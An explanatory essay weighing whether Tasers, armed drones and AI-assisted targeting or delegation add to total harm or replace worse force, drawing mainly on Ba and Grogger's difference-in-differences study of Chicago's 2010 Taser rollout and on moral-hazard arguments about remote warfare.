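# Whether cheaper and more distant harm is used more often: Tasers, remote force and AI delegation

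## How a cheaper way to do harm can raise or lower the total

New technology often makes it easier, safer or more remote to hurt or coerce someone. Pepper spray and the Taser did this for police officers, and armed drones did it for air forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does it for armies that pick targets, companies that chase debts and individuals who fake sexual images of people they know. Such a tool reduces total harm when people use it in place of something worse, and increases it when they use it on someone they would otherwise have left alone. Both can happen at once, and the dispute is about which effect is larger. Researchers have measured this best for police Tasers, so the basic ideas are easiest to explain with that example.

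Suppose an officer orders a man to move away from a shop doorway, and the man stays where he is. Without a Taser, the officer can keep talking, take him by the arm or, if the man produces a weapon, draw a gun. Talking may take twenty minutes, and grabbing him may start a fight in which one of them breaks a hand. With a Taser, the officer can also stand a few metres back, fire, and handcuff the man while he is on the ground. This may spare both of them an injury if the officer would otherwise have fought him, but if the officer would otherwise have kept talking, it gives the man a very painful electric shock he would have avoided.

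### What a Taser is, and when officers may use one

A Taser, or conducted energy device, is a handheld weapon that fires wired darts to incapacitate a person with an electric current. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) gives the output as 50,000 volts and 0.004 amps, enough to make the muscles contract involuntarily. On many models, an officer can also press the handset against someone's body, which causes pain without the same loss of muscle control. Police call this a drive stun. They class the Taser as a less-lethal weapon, meaning it should subdue a person with a lower risk of death than a firearm. Most people who are hit have minor injuries or none, but some fall badly and some die. *Conducted Energy Devices* (National Institute of Justice, 2019) cites a Reuters investigation that found 1,005 deaths in the United States after encounters in which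 officers used the weapon. In 153 of them, a coroner or medical examiner named it as a cause or contributing factor. More than 15,000 American police agencies have adopted the Taser.

Police departments try to match the force an officer may use to the resistance the officer meets, and many set out the options in a written use-of-force continuum. The National Institute of Justice describes a typical continuum that starts with the officer's presence and goes up through spoken instructions and commands, light and then hard physical handling, and pepper spray and batons to lethal weapons. Departments have disagreed about where the Taser belongs. Some put it just below the gun, for serious confrontations only, while others treated it as a mid-level tool and used it more freely.

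The Chicago Police Department's draft order *De-escalation, Response to Resistance, and Use of Force* (2026) sets out such a ladder in detail. It classes the man in the doorway as a "passive resister", someone who disobeys by not moving. Officers may grip his arm or put pressure on his joints, but they may not fire a Taser at him. They may use one against an "active resister", who pulls away, flails or runs, and against an "assailant", who uses or threatens force likely to injure someone. The department's separate draft *Taser Use Incidents* (2025) is stricter, and bars officers from using a Taser on someone only for running away or to make someone comply through pain.

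The model policy in the Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Incapacitating Weapons* calls for officers to weigh all the circumstances rather than follow a ladder of force, because a fixed sequence can lead an officer to use more force when a person is confused or mentally ill and doesn't respond. Like the ladder policies, it forbids Taser use against passive resistance. Both kinds of policy leave officers some discretion, and officers can still break the rules.

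### The officer's choice

Ba and Grogger studied what happened when Chicago began issuing Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010, and they sketch a model of that choice. An officer wants to arrest someone and has three options: no force, which means talking; low force, such as grabbing or holding; and high force, such as a firearm. The officer picks whichever has the lowest expected cost to the officer. Four things go into the cost: the time the incident takes, the risk of injury to the officer, the risk of injury to the other person, and the risk of an official sanction. The injury to the other person counts only as far as the officer cares about it. Ba and Grogger give the model in words, but it amounts to this:

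*cost of an option = time + own injury + w × the other person's injury + sanction*

Here *w* is the weight the officer puts on the other person's injury, and the last three terms are risks. An officer with *w* at zero cares whether the person gets hurt only if it leads to trouble.

Talking has small drawbacks for an officer when resistance is slight and large ones when someone is attacking, and the reverse is true of a gun. So under fairly ordinary conditions, the officer talks at low resistance, uses hands at moderate resistance and draws a gun at high resistance. The officer's threshold is the lowest level of resistance at which they will use force, which here is the point where they switch from talking to using their hands.

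Now add the Taser. It may cost the officer less than a fistfight, because there is less risk of getting hurt, and less than a gun, because the consequences for the other person are less dire and a sanction is less likely. The officer then shifts encounters to the Taser from both sides. Some invented costs make the mechanism visible:

| Encounter | Talking | Hands | Gun | Taser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
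| A man refuses to move | 4 | 7 | 50 | 5 |
| A man raises his fists | 15 | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| A man advances with a knife | 60 | 45 | 25 | 18 |

Before getting a Taser, the officer talks to the first man, wrestles the second and shoots at the third. With the Taser, the officer still talks to the first man, since 4 is less than 5, but uses the Taser on the other two. The officer uses force twice either way, because the Taser only replaces the wrestling and the shooting.

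Suppose the department scraps the paperwork for Taser use, which lowers the Taser's figure by 2 in every row. Nothing changes for the men with the fists and the knife. But the Taser's figure in the first encounter is now 3, below the 4 for talking, so the officer shocks the man in the doorway. Officers now use force in three encounters instead of two. The total rises only if the new option becomes preferable to using no force in at least some encounters where officers previously used none. If it is preferable only to the fistfight and the gun, it changes just the kind of force used. Ba and Grogger suggest that this rise could happen with real Tasers because persuasion is slow and the weapon is quick. Policing researchers call the result "lazy cop syndrome". A police leader quoted by the Stanford Center for Racial Justice thought he had seen it, recalling "a loss of verbal skills by officers"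 after his department took up Tasers.

The reports that Chicago officers filed between 2005 and 2015, which Ba and Grogger obtained through freedom of information requests, give some idea of realistic values for the injury terms. Officers were injured in 16.5 percent of Taser incidents, 26 percent of incidents involving what the paper calls intermediate force (pepper spray, police dogs and the like), and 53.6 percent of those involving major force such as punches and batons. An officer who thinks mainly of personal safety therefore has a reason to switch to the Taser from either. Subjects were injured in 36.9 percent of Taser incidents, against 22.3 percent for intermediate force and 41 percent for major force. Compared with intermediate force, then, Tasers went with fewer injuries to officers but more to subjects. These are raw rates from different kinds of encounter, with no information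 on how bad the injuries were, so they don't show what a Taser would have done in any particular fight.

The model assumes an officer who is already trying to arrest someone, so the number of encounters is fixed. But a cheaper tool may also lead people to start more encounters. This seems especially relevant to an AI-equipped actor, meaning a person, agency, army or company that uses AI to choose, aim, prepare or carry out an act, such as a commander whose software recommends targets or a lender whose software drafts lawsuits. The term excludes AI systems that act on nobody's behalf. A lender that used to write off small debts because suing cost too much may begin to sue once the paperwork is nearly free. Those lawsuits would add to the total, since they wouldn't replace milder or harsher ones.

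### Substitution, added use and total harm

Substitution means using the new tool instead of another kind of force that the actor would have used. Added use means using it where no force, or no harmful act, would otherwise have occurred. Writers on punishment call added use "net-widening". According to *From Decarceration to E-carceration*, opponents of electronic ankle monitors argue that the devices were supposed to replace prison but bring more people under control.

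Both ideas depend on what would have happened without the tool, which nobody observes. For *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force*, the sociologist Sierra-Arévalo (2019) spent about 1,020 hours with officers in three American cities and collected stories that fit one idea, the other, or something in between. In one, an officer had his finger on the trigger, believing that a man with schizophrenia was pulling a gun from his waistband. A partner fired a Taser, and the object turned out to be a wallet. If the officer's account is right, the Taser substituted for a shooting and probably saved the man's life.

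A second case is harder to classify. An officer arrived at a traffic stop of a car linked to a report of a man with a gun. He saw a passenger fidgeting and put his Taser's red laser dot on the man's chest. The man held still, and the officers found no weapon. The officer told Sierra-Arévalo that he had not thought he needed his firearm. Without the Taser, he might have pointed the gun anyway, in which case the Taser replaced a worse threat with a milder one. Or he might just have told the man to show his hands, in which case the Taser added a threat.

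Cases like the second may also go uncounted. Sierra-Arévalo regards pointing a Taser as a use of force, and calls the laser technique "hidden" use because it leaves no mark on the person and no spent darts. The Chicago Police Department's draft order does not classify merely displaying the weapon or its laser as a discharge. If departments count such displays differently, two cities with identical policing could report different amounts of force.

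Even a perfect count of harmful acts would not show whether people are better off, because some acts do more harm than others. Total harm is the number of acts multiplied by the average harm per act.

A hypothetical police force uses physical force 20 times a year, doing 10 units of harm each time, for a total of 200. It then buys a tool that does 4 units of harm per use. If officers use the tool in 15 of those 20 cases and physical force in the other 5, the total falls by 90 units to 110 (15 × 4 + 5 × 10). But they may also use the tool in cases where they would previously have used no force. Each of these added uses does 4 units of harm, so 23 or more would push the total above the original 200. With 30, the total would be 230.

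In general, if the old method does *h* units of harm, the tool does *t*, and the tool replaces *s* uses, total harm rises when

*added uses > s × (h − t) / t*

Average harm per use falls in every version of the example. In the last version, 50 uses average 4.6 units each, less than half the original 10, yet total harm rises. A researcher who looked only at harm per incident would report a success. Ba and Grogger criticize most earlier Taser research for examining whether injuries per incident fell but not whether incidents became more common. In their own Chicago data, the number of incidents first rose, then fell after retraining.

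The break-even number depends heavily on how much harm each use of the tool does. If each use does 1 unit of harm, the police force in the example could add 135 uses before total harm rose. At 8 units, it could add only 3. But people would presumably also use a milder tool more often.

The formula also assumes that the tool replaces something worse. If the 15 replaced cases had been firm holds at 2 units each, switching to a 4-unit tool would have doubled the harm in those cases, even with no added uses. The Chicago injury rates suggest that this could happen in practice. Measuring *t* is also difficult. Ba and Grogger cite a study by Robert Kaminski and colleagues in which Tasers injured 81 percent of subjects if dart punctures count as injuries, and 32 percent if they don't.

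### Four things a technology can change

So far "cheaper" has meant several different things. A new technology can change the financial cost of the act, the physical danger to the user, the user's distance from the victim, and the user's sense of having done it.

The Taser changes how much time, money, effort and risk of punishment using force involves. It also changes the chance that the user gets hurt. The officers whom Sierra-Arévalo interviewed talked about both. One explained that his job was to end a fight quickly, and then listed the ways a fistfight could leave him with a broken jaw or dead.

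People who use force from further away are usually safer, but distance and danger can vary separately. A guard who strikes a prisoner in restraints is close and in little danger, while a soldier firing artillery may be far from the target and under fire. With Tasers the distances are modest. Models released between 2011 and 2018 reach 25 feet, and the current TASER 10 reaches 45 feet (13.7 metres), according to a comparison sheet from the manufacturer, Axon (2024). Axon argues in *A New Era in Less-Lethal Technology* that the extra range gives officers more time and space to calm a situation down. Axon sells the weapon, but its claim is plausible, so distance could reduce the use of force as well as encourage it.

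The last of the four is moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as doing wrong. The choice model would include part of this discomfort in *w*, the weight on the other person's injury. Using a Taser probably does little to reduce an officer's sense of responsibility, because the officer aims, pulls the trigger and watches the person fall, and in Chicago must then justify each discharge in writing. Delegation, having another person or a machine carry out an act on one's behalf, could reduce it much more, because the person who gives the instruction, the principal, may never see the victim or even decide who the victim is. Experimenters have tested whether delegation makes people more willing to do wrong.

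Evidence for one of the four is not evidence for the others. If officers with Tasers use more force, that may be because the weapon is quick and keeps them safe, and we can infer little from it about whether killing is easier from another continent. If volunteers in a laboratory cheat more when a machine does the cheating, we can't infer how safety affects soldiers, because nobody in the experiment was in physical danger. The four also combine differently among different users of AI. A clerk who approves a list of debtors to sue was never in danger and never met the debtors. Software that draws up the list reduces the work each case takes, and perhaps also the clerk's sense of having chosen anyone.

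## Three views: more harm, less harm, or whatever the rules allow

People who write about Tasers, drones and autonomous weapons disagree about whether such tools mostly add to the use of force or mostly replace other kinds of force, and why. The added-use view is that people do more harm as harm gets easier, and that the extra harm outweighs the harm the tool prevents. The substitution view is that people mostly use the tool in place of guns, bombs and fistfights. The rules view is that the tool itself matters little, because law, training and supervision determine how often people use it and on whom.

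Some people hold parts of all three views. In the interview *Use of Force and Conducted Energy Devices* (2012), the criminologist Geoffrey Alpert calls the Taser "a wonderful tool" and recommends it as an alternative to deadly force. He also complains that officers overuse it, and wants better management to fix that.

### Easier harm means more of it

Alpert mostly objects that some "very lazy officers" use the Taser too early in an encounter, because it is easier than putting their hands on someone. When officers tell him they had no other option, he wonders what they did before Tasers, and answers that they grabbed the person and perhaps wrestled. This complicates his complaint, because an officer who uses a Taser instead of wrestling is substituting one kind of force for another. Force is used more often only when the shock replaces talking.

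Officers can use a Taser in too many incidents, and they can also shock the same person too many times. *Police Use of Force, Tasers and Other Less-Lethal Weapons* (2011), a National Institute of Justice report by Alpert and five colleagues, makes this distinction. A standard shock lasts five seconds, and the officer can then give another. The researchers favored a limit of three. A count of incidents misses repeated shocks, because a person shocked six times counts as one incident, just like a person shocked once. The researchers thought the weapon's ease of use and popularity raised "the specter of overuse", and they wanted research on whether officers who carry Tasers perceive threats differently from officers who don't.

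Some supporters of the weapon share the worry. A Taser instructor who credits it with saving scores of lives wrote in Police1 about "ECD Mentality", meaning over-reliance on electronic control devices. A task force under Maryland's Attorney General, in a report posted by the ACLU of Maryland (2017), found that the manufacturer's training materials and early police training had understated the danger. Together with the weapon's ease of use, this appeared to have led officers across the country to rely on it too much, particularly against low-level threats. In Ba and Grogger's model of the officer's choice, underestimating the danger would affect the term for the other person's injury. An officer who thinks a shock is nearly harmless has little reason to hold back, however much the officer cares about the person.

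Writers on war call a similar mechanism moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risks because somebody else bears the cost, as when a driver parks carelessly because the insurer pays for scratches. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied the term to armed drones in a New York Times essay, *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (2012). They start from Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder a king and take his throne. Gyges runs almost no risk and needn't kill any guards on the way, but neither fact gives him a right to kill the king. Kaag and Kreps think governments with drones are similarly liable to treat their ability to kill safely as a justification for killing.

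They also describe how this could prolong wars. Targeted killing has never been so "cheap and easy", they write, and when few of a country's own soldiers die, few of its voters object. The people who live under the drones suffer most of the harm but have no vote in the matter. Kaag and Kreps give the example of the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits how long an American president can keep forces in hostilities without Congress. When asked why continued military strikes did not violate it, the Obama administration argued that the law did not apply because the strikes involved no ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties.

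Accuracy might have a similar effect. In a passage that appears in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise, Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*, Kaag and Kreps suggest that accuracy could make policymakers "lax" about whom to target. A missile may hit exactly the man it was meant for even though the category used to put him on the list, such as "enemy combatant", is very vague.

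Carlos Sháněl (2026), in *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier*, extends the argument to robots. Coffins coming home remind the public of a war's toll, and a government that can promise fewer of them may find it easier to keep fighting or take on new missions. He grants that robots could spare soldiers' lives, and that human soldiers panic and commit atrocities. But he argues that sparing soldiers also makes force politically easier to use.

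The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, compares this to supply and demand. If war becomes cheaper for a country, the country will "consume" more of it. Ord thinks the argument has force, and he finds it striking that it also applies to ambulances and blood transfusions, since they save soldiers' lives too. He expects them to encourage about as many extra wars as drones do for each thousand lives saved on the home side. Hardly anyone looks for such an effect in battlefield medicine. Conscription would have the opposite effect, since it exposes politicians' own children to the danger.

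But Ord also finds gaps in the argument. War becomes less burdensome partly because fewer people die in it, so a country might fight more wars and still cause fewer deaths. Some wars may be worth fighting, such as an intervention to stop the genocide in Rwanda. The advantage may also end once the other side has drones. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that moral hazard applies to restraint too, because leaders who hold back from using force don't suffer the consequences, which fall on the civilians whom terrorists go on to kill. So using force can do more good than harm even where none would otherwise have been used.

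In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz raise a different worry about lethal autonomous weapons, one that does not depend on the user's safety. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Supporters point out that soldiers massacre people out of rage and fear, which machines do not feel. Renic and Schwarz agree, but reply that some of the worst killing in history was dispassionate. Officials put people into a category, and their subordinates systematically killed them. In the Boer War, British commanders organised sweeps like a shooting party and counted a weekly "bag". In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and troops came to regard anyone in peasant clothes as a potential enemy.

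Renic and Schwarz borrow an explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how people's inhibitions against violence weaken. Kelman thought that people harm others more readily when an authority approves. An operator with seconds to act may treat the computer as that authority, because it seems neutral and cleverer than any person, and the operator can't check its reasoning. Kelman also blamed routine. When an organisation splits killing into small technical tasks, people have fewer chances to ask whether to go ahead. He also thought killing was easier when the victims no longer seemed human. Targeting software treats a person as a pattern in data, and Renic and Schwarz think the operator, who is only following a procedure, also becomes less of a moral agent. They see earlier signs of this in the American drone programme, about which Barack Obama said that "the machinery of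 it started becoming too easy".

The history Renic and Schwarz cite can also support the rules view. Soldiers in Vietnam had no autonomous weapons, yet their commanders demanded high body counts and got them. This suggests that the incentive was to blame and that a better one might have helped. Renic and Schwarz would answer that soldiers in a cruel system sometimes relent, whereas an autonomous weapon can't recognise a reason to.

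### The new tool replaces something worse

Axon, the company that makes Tasers, wants a world where "bullets are obsolete", according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its case for Tasers is easiest to understand when officers have already drawn their guns. Alpert and his colleagues describe an incident in Columbia, South Carolina, where the city police had no Tasers. Police were seeking a 370-pound man over domestic violence. He came at an officer with a piece of metal, and pepper spray did not stop him. He then retreated to his kitchen, picked up a knife and began to stab himself, while officers pointed their guns at him and waited for another agency to bring a Taser. He cut himself more than 100 times before it arrived. It worked at once, and the officers handcuffed him. If he had run at them with the knife, they might well have shot him.

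Departments bought Tasers hoping for many such outcomes. Law Officer's *Less Lethal, Not Less Responsible*, a trade article for police, claims that shootings, injuries and workers' compensation claims have fallen dramatically in agency after agency. The claim is based on practitioners' experience, with no comparison group. The article also says that many officers spend about $1,000 of their own money on a Taser. That is good evidence that officers find it useful, but they might value it for sparing a suspect's life, avoiding a fistfight or saving twenty minutes of talk.

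Axon has tried to take the idea further by removing the officer from the scene. In June 2022, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, it announced that it was developing a Taser to mount on a small drone or robot. A human operator would decide whether to fire, and software would help with the aim. Axon's founder, Rick Smith, said in Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) that the only workable response to a mass shooter at the time was another person with a gun. He imagined drones installed in buildings like sprinklers, at a similar or lower cost. Fortune (2022) reported that Axon paused the project within days. Most of its ethics board had already advised against even a pilot, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon is still interested in drones, and Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become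 exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*, reports a $1.2 billion deal that covers police in the United States and Canada.

Along with the Taser drone, Axon published rules for its use. One requires operators who are in no immediate danger to calm things down whenever they can and to use the least force necessary. This rule reflects the argument that operators can wait longer before using force when they are safe. An officer a few steps from a man with a knife may shoot early because a mistake could be fatal to the officer, whereas an operator in another room who waits too long would lose only the drone.

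Some writers on war reason the same way. The political theorist Michael Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, notes that a drone can hover until a good moment to strike. Ord adds that because a drone has no pilot on board to lose, an air force can fly it closer to the target than a bomber and see more clearly who is there. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, expects a further gain from machines because they have no emotions to distort their decisions.

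The waiting argument works best when waiting would have endangered only the operator. It fits the man in the kitchen fairly well, although he was hurting himself. It fits Smith's own example of a school shooting badly, since a child may die with each second of delay. An operator who is safe also has less reason to stay away, not just less reason to fire early. Police who would have left an armed man alone in his house until morning, because going in was too dangerous, might send in a drone at midnight.

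Supporters of military drones usually compare them with bombers. Henry Crumpton, a former CIA officer interviewed in *The Moral Case for Drones* (Shane, 2012), asked people to compare drone strikes with the firebombing of Dresden. He thought better technology had made the public less willing to tolerate civilian deaths. If so, precision makes killing bystanders less morally acceptable, which is nearly the opposite of what Kaag and Kreps fear.

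The philosopher Bradley Strawser goes further and argues that using drones may be obligatory, as Bertram (2012) reports in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*. Scholars who hold this view reason that governments shouldn't expose soldiers to danger when a machine could be sent instead. Good Authority also describes this position. The duty applies only to missions that are already justified. It concerns whether a commander should send a drone instead of a pilot. It doesn't settle whether to strike at all, and the added-use view is about strikes that would not otherwise have happened.

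Ord argues that whether drones spare civilians depends on what they replace. Drones probably spare civilians when they replace high-altitude bombing. But in Pakistan the United States used them mostly to kill particular people, a job once done by police, soldiers or covert teams on the ground. Ord finds it plausible that people on the ground could identify targets more reliably, though he notes that some early figures point the other way. If he is right about this, drones are probably safer for civilians than bombers but more dangerous than ground teams. Ord therefore suggests that a treaty against aerial bombing might do more good than one against drones.

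### The same tool under different rules

Alpert thinks a police department can manage the problem he describes, but only if it has a strong policy, training that makes the policy known, supervisors who keep watch, and consequences for officers who ignore the policy. He says chiefs should look for officers who use more force than others in the same situations, and then find out whether the officer or the assignment explains the difference. On this account, the Taser's effect on the amount of force depends on the department, so it makes little sense to ask about its effect in general.

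Departments had different rules for Taser use. Alpert and his colleagues describe a survey of more than 500 agencies by the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research group. Six in ten allowed officers to use a Taser on someone who tensed and pulled away from handcuffs, and most of the rest did not. Only 23 percent banned it outright on people already in handcuffs, though many others restricted it to special circumstances. The threshold for using the weapon therefore depended partly on the department. Stanford Law School's *Model Use of Force Policy* (2022) sets preconditions that officers must satisfy before any use.

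The rules can also be bad. The Police Executive Research Forum published Taser guidelines in 2005 and replaced them in 2011. Police1's *TASER guidelines updated for first time since 2005* criticizes the first version for discouraging officers from using the weapon in some situations that called for it and encouraging them to use it in others that did not.

Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), applies the rules view to military AI. He argues that if nobody answers for a strike that software recommended, it is because an institution chose to let that happen or failed to prevent it. He compares the commander to a Navy captain whose ship collides through negligence while she is asleep in her cabin. The Navy removes her anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. A commander can likewise set limits on what an autonomous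 system may attack, let it act within them, and answer for the result. Software may even help by recording what information the commander had and which options the commander rejected. Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller, whom Renic and Schwarz discuss, also regard autonomous weapons as tools that carry out human instructions.

Filler thinks that a commander who chooses a familiar method over a more precise AI system, and so kills civilians whom the system would have spared, has also done wrong. But he accepts much of the added-use view. He warns that AI can be a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel that a procedure authorised the violence and they did not. He also warns that a confident forecast of an enemy attack can make striking first seem like a technical necessity, and he thinks that distance removes a personal danger that used to make people hesitate.

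So Filler and his opponents largely agree about the temptation but differ over whether institutions can resist it. His example of the captain suggests that resisting it requires enforcing the rules. Captains expect to lose their commands after a collision because the Navy does remove them. An army could copy the rule word for word and still get no benefit if it never disciplined anyone for approving a bad recommendation.

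Walzer holds that the same moral rules apply to a drone as to a sniper's rifle. But he calls the drone a "dangerously tempting technology", because a government that can kill without risk to its own people will want to do so more often, and will relax its rules to allow it. His main example is a 2012 New York Times report that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants. Under that method, a missile could kill several men nobody knew anything about, and the official civilian toll would be zero. Walzer also fears that governments will add people to their lists of enemies just because drones can reach them. He writes that American officials tried to add Afghan drug dealers, and that NATO allies apparently stopped them.

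If Walzer is right, supporters of the rules view can't treat the rules as separate from the tool. A department or a government may have loose rules because the tool made strict ones inconvenient. In the War Powers case, the administration read the existing law as depending on danger to American troops, and the strikes put them in almost no danger.

### What would count against each view

The three views part on five questions. For each question, the table lists a result that each view would find hard to explain.

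| Question | Against the added-use view | Against the substitution view | Against the rules view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does total use rise? | Total force stays level or falls after officers get the tool, with no change in the rules | Total force rises so much that total harm rises too | Force changes by about the same amount under strict and loose rules |
| Is distance itself a cause? | People are no readier to do harm from far away when danger and effort are equal | Operators who are out of danger act sooner instead of waiting | Distance makes people readier to do harm even under the same training and supervision |
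| Does delegating to a machine weaken restraint? | People ask machines to do no more wrong than they would do themselves | People cause more wrong through machines, and the machines seldom refuse | People delegate just as much wrong when they know they will have to answer for it |
| Does any of this appear in real AI use? | AI-equipped actors commit no more harmful acts than before | Harmful acts multiply, and few of them replace anything worse | Harmful acts multiply equally under very different laws and policies |
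| Can rules reverse it? | Use falls under stricter rules and stays down for years, though the tool is as easy as ever | Officers use the tool less, and no worse kind of force increases | Use stays the same after authorities tighten the rules and enforce them |

The added-use and substitution views could both be right about total use. A department might record 30 extra Taser incidents and five fewer shootings, which would mean more force but probably less harm. A study that counts only Taser incidents can't show whether either view is right, because that count always rises when a department buys its first Tasers.

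People who expect distance to increase the use of force make two different arguments. Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator quoted in a Cato Unbound essay, warned of a "PlayStation" mentality to killing. He was concerned with how remoteness affects the person at the controls. Kaag and Kreps argue that force is used more when it puts the attacker in less danger. That argument would apply equally to a soldier in an invulnerable tank ten metres from the victim. If experiments found that distance has no effect when danger is equal, Alston would be wrong, but Kaag and Kreps's argument would be largely unaffected.

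Delegation involves at least two parties, and an experiment may test only one of them. A person might ask a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves, and the machine might be more or less likely than a human subordinate to comply. An officer who approves targets from a list is in a different position, because the software proposes the act and the officer only has to agree. Renic and Schwarz worry mainly about that kind of deference, so experiments in which people give the orders test their argument only indirectly.

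Outside the laboratory, the main problem is the lack of a comparison. An army may adopt targeting software just as a war begins, when its strikes would have increased anyway. For some uses of AI, such as the lender suing over small debts or a teenager making a fake nude image of a classmate, it is also hard to name a worse act that the new one might have replaced. The substitution view is much weaker in such cases than it is for police with guns.

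Changes in the rules test the substitution view most directly. If Tasers mostly replace fists, batons and guns, officers should go back to using those when their department restricts Tasers. If Taser use falls and other kinds of force don't rise, many of the earlier shocks were not replacing other force.

The rules view has a different weakness. It can explain any result afterwards, because someone can always find a policy or a sergeant to credit or blame. Its supporters need to say in advance which departments will see an increase in the use of force. Because Walzer and others expect rules to loosen under temptation, a fall in the first year after a reform is weaker evidence than one that continues after the chief who ordered the reform has left.

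## Did Tasers increase the total amount of police force?

The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 use-of-force incidents in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007, the year after. Police in Orlando, Florida, also reported a sharp rise after adopting Tasers. Police in Austin, Texas, reported a fall, though it is unclear whether their records count incidents or the officers involved. These figures come from two studies mainly about other outcomes. When Ba and Grogger reviewed the research for their 2018 paper on Chicago, they found nothing else on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often.

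Counts like these can't show whether Tasers increased the total amount of force. If crime rose in Washington State between 2005 and 2007, or the drug trade became more violent, troopers would have used more force with or without Tasers. To separate the effect of Tasers from other changes, researchers need a similar group of officers whose access to Tasers stayed the same, which the Chicago Police Department happened to have.

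### The Chicago rollout

Until March 2010, only Chicago's sergeants and field training officers carried Tasers. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every car. The sergeants and training officers, whom Ba and Grogger together call "sergeants", kept theirs. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in a group that gets a tool and subtracts the change in a similar group whose access stays the same. If a violent summer leads both groups to use more force, the subtraction cancels the shared increase.

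Ba and Grogger had reports of 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, none involving juveniles. They classified each incident by the most serious force used and calculated monthly rates per 100 officers. Before 2010, a patrol officer who wanted a Taser at the scene may have called a sergeant to bring one, so they limited the comparison group to incidents that sergeants handled without patrol officers.

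| Monthly incidents per 100 officers | Jan 2005 to Feb 2010 | Mar 2010 to Aug 2012 | Sept 2012 to Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, all other incidents | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.37 |
| **Patrol officers, total** | **2.59** | **3.12** | **2.63** |
| Sergeants, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Sergeants, all other incidents | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.68 |
| **Sergeants, total** | **1.62** | **1.87** | **2.03** |

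The totals include a small number of reported incidents in which officers used no force.

Between the first two periods, patrol officers' Taser incidents rose by 0.53 and their other figures did not change, so the Taser use appears to have added to total force. Some of that rise probably had another cause, because sergeants also used more force after March 2010, by 0.25 incidents, although they had carried Tasers all along. Subtracting the sergeants' increase leaves 0.28, which Ba and Grogger estimate more precisely at 0.277. That is a rise of just over 10 percent on the old level, or about 33 extra incidents a year for every 1,000 patrol officers.

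Estimated the same way, the rollout led to 0.518 extra Taser incidents per 100 officers each month. So a little over half of the new Taser incidents added to total reported force, and the rest replaced other kinds of force. The clearest falls were in minor force, such as holds, and intermediate force, such as pepper spray. The fall in major force, such as punches and batons, was tiny and could easily have been due to chance.

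The 10 percent figure is uncertain. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the conventional margin of error runs from a 2 percent fall to a 23 percent rise. It also depends on subtracting the sergeants' absolute change from the patrol officers'. In percentage terms, patrol officers' force rose by 20 percent and sergeants' by 15 percent, so the increase due to Tasers would be only about 4 percent. Ba and Grogger also tried a percentage-based version, and nearly all the effects were in the same direction. They preferred the absolute version because the two groups' percentage trends had often diverged before 2010, which makes sergeants a poorer comparison group in percentage terms.

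The reporting rules may also have inflated the rise. A Chicago officer who stopped a fleeing man with a Taser had to file a report, but one who caught and handcuffed him using ordinary holds did not, unless someone claimed an injury. Some of the apparently new incidents may therefore be arrests that used to involve an unrecorded hold. If so, the Taser replaced a milder kind of force in those arrests and did not add new uses of force.

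### Did force fall after the retraining?

Taser incidents in Chicago dropped abruptly in late 2012, just after the department bought a new model and required officers to become certified in its use. The manufacturer had also rewritten its training course since the 2010 rollout. The new materials covered risks to the heart and lungs, people especially vulnerable to a shock, and officers' personal liability for excessive force. In Ba and Grogger's model, lessons like these would lead officers to expect worse consequences from using a Taser.

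Ba and Grogger conclude that "training appears to matter". It may well, but sergeants and patrol officers got the new weapon, certification and course at about the same time. No group continued with the old training, so the retrained officers have no comparison group. Taser use fell by about half among patrol officers and by nearly half among sergeants, which makes a common cause likely but doesn't show which one it was.

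Ba and Grogger estimate that, after the retraining, giving patrol officers Tasers reduced the total number of force incidents by 14 percent. This estimate is statistically firmer than the earlier rise, but it supports the substitution view less than it seems to, because patrol officers' total did not fall. It rose by 0.04, from 2.59 incidents a month before the rollout to 2.63 after the retraining, while the sergeants' total rose by 0.41, from 1.62 to 2.03. The reported drop of about 0.37 is the difference between these two increases.

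Some evidence still supports the estimate. Before 2010 the two groups' totals had moved in parallel, and a formal test found no sign that they were diverging. Perhaps policing in Chicago was getting rougher, and the Tasers kept patrol officers' use of force from rising as the sergeants' did.

However, the separate estimates for each type of force make this hard to accept. Together, they imply that Tasers led to 0.51 more Taser incidents and 0.88 fewer incidents of all other kinds. One use of a Taser can replace at most one use of something else, so replacement alone can't explain a drop 1.7 times as large as the rise. People might have surrendered at the sight of the weapon, preventing fights that would otherwise have been reported. The other possibility is that sergeants had stopped being a good comparison.

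The sergeants' figures suggest that the retraining affected them too. Between the second period and the third, their Taser incidents fell by 0.29 per 100 officers, and their use of other intermediate force rose by the same amount. They seem to have replaced Tasers with pepper spray or something similar. If they did so because of the retraining, then the sergeants, who served as the comparison group, were changing weapons for the same reason as the patrol officers, and subtracting one group's change from the other's no longer isolates the effect of the 2010 rollout. About two-thirds of the estimated fall in patrol officers' use of intermediate force comes from the sergeants' increase.

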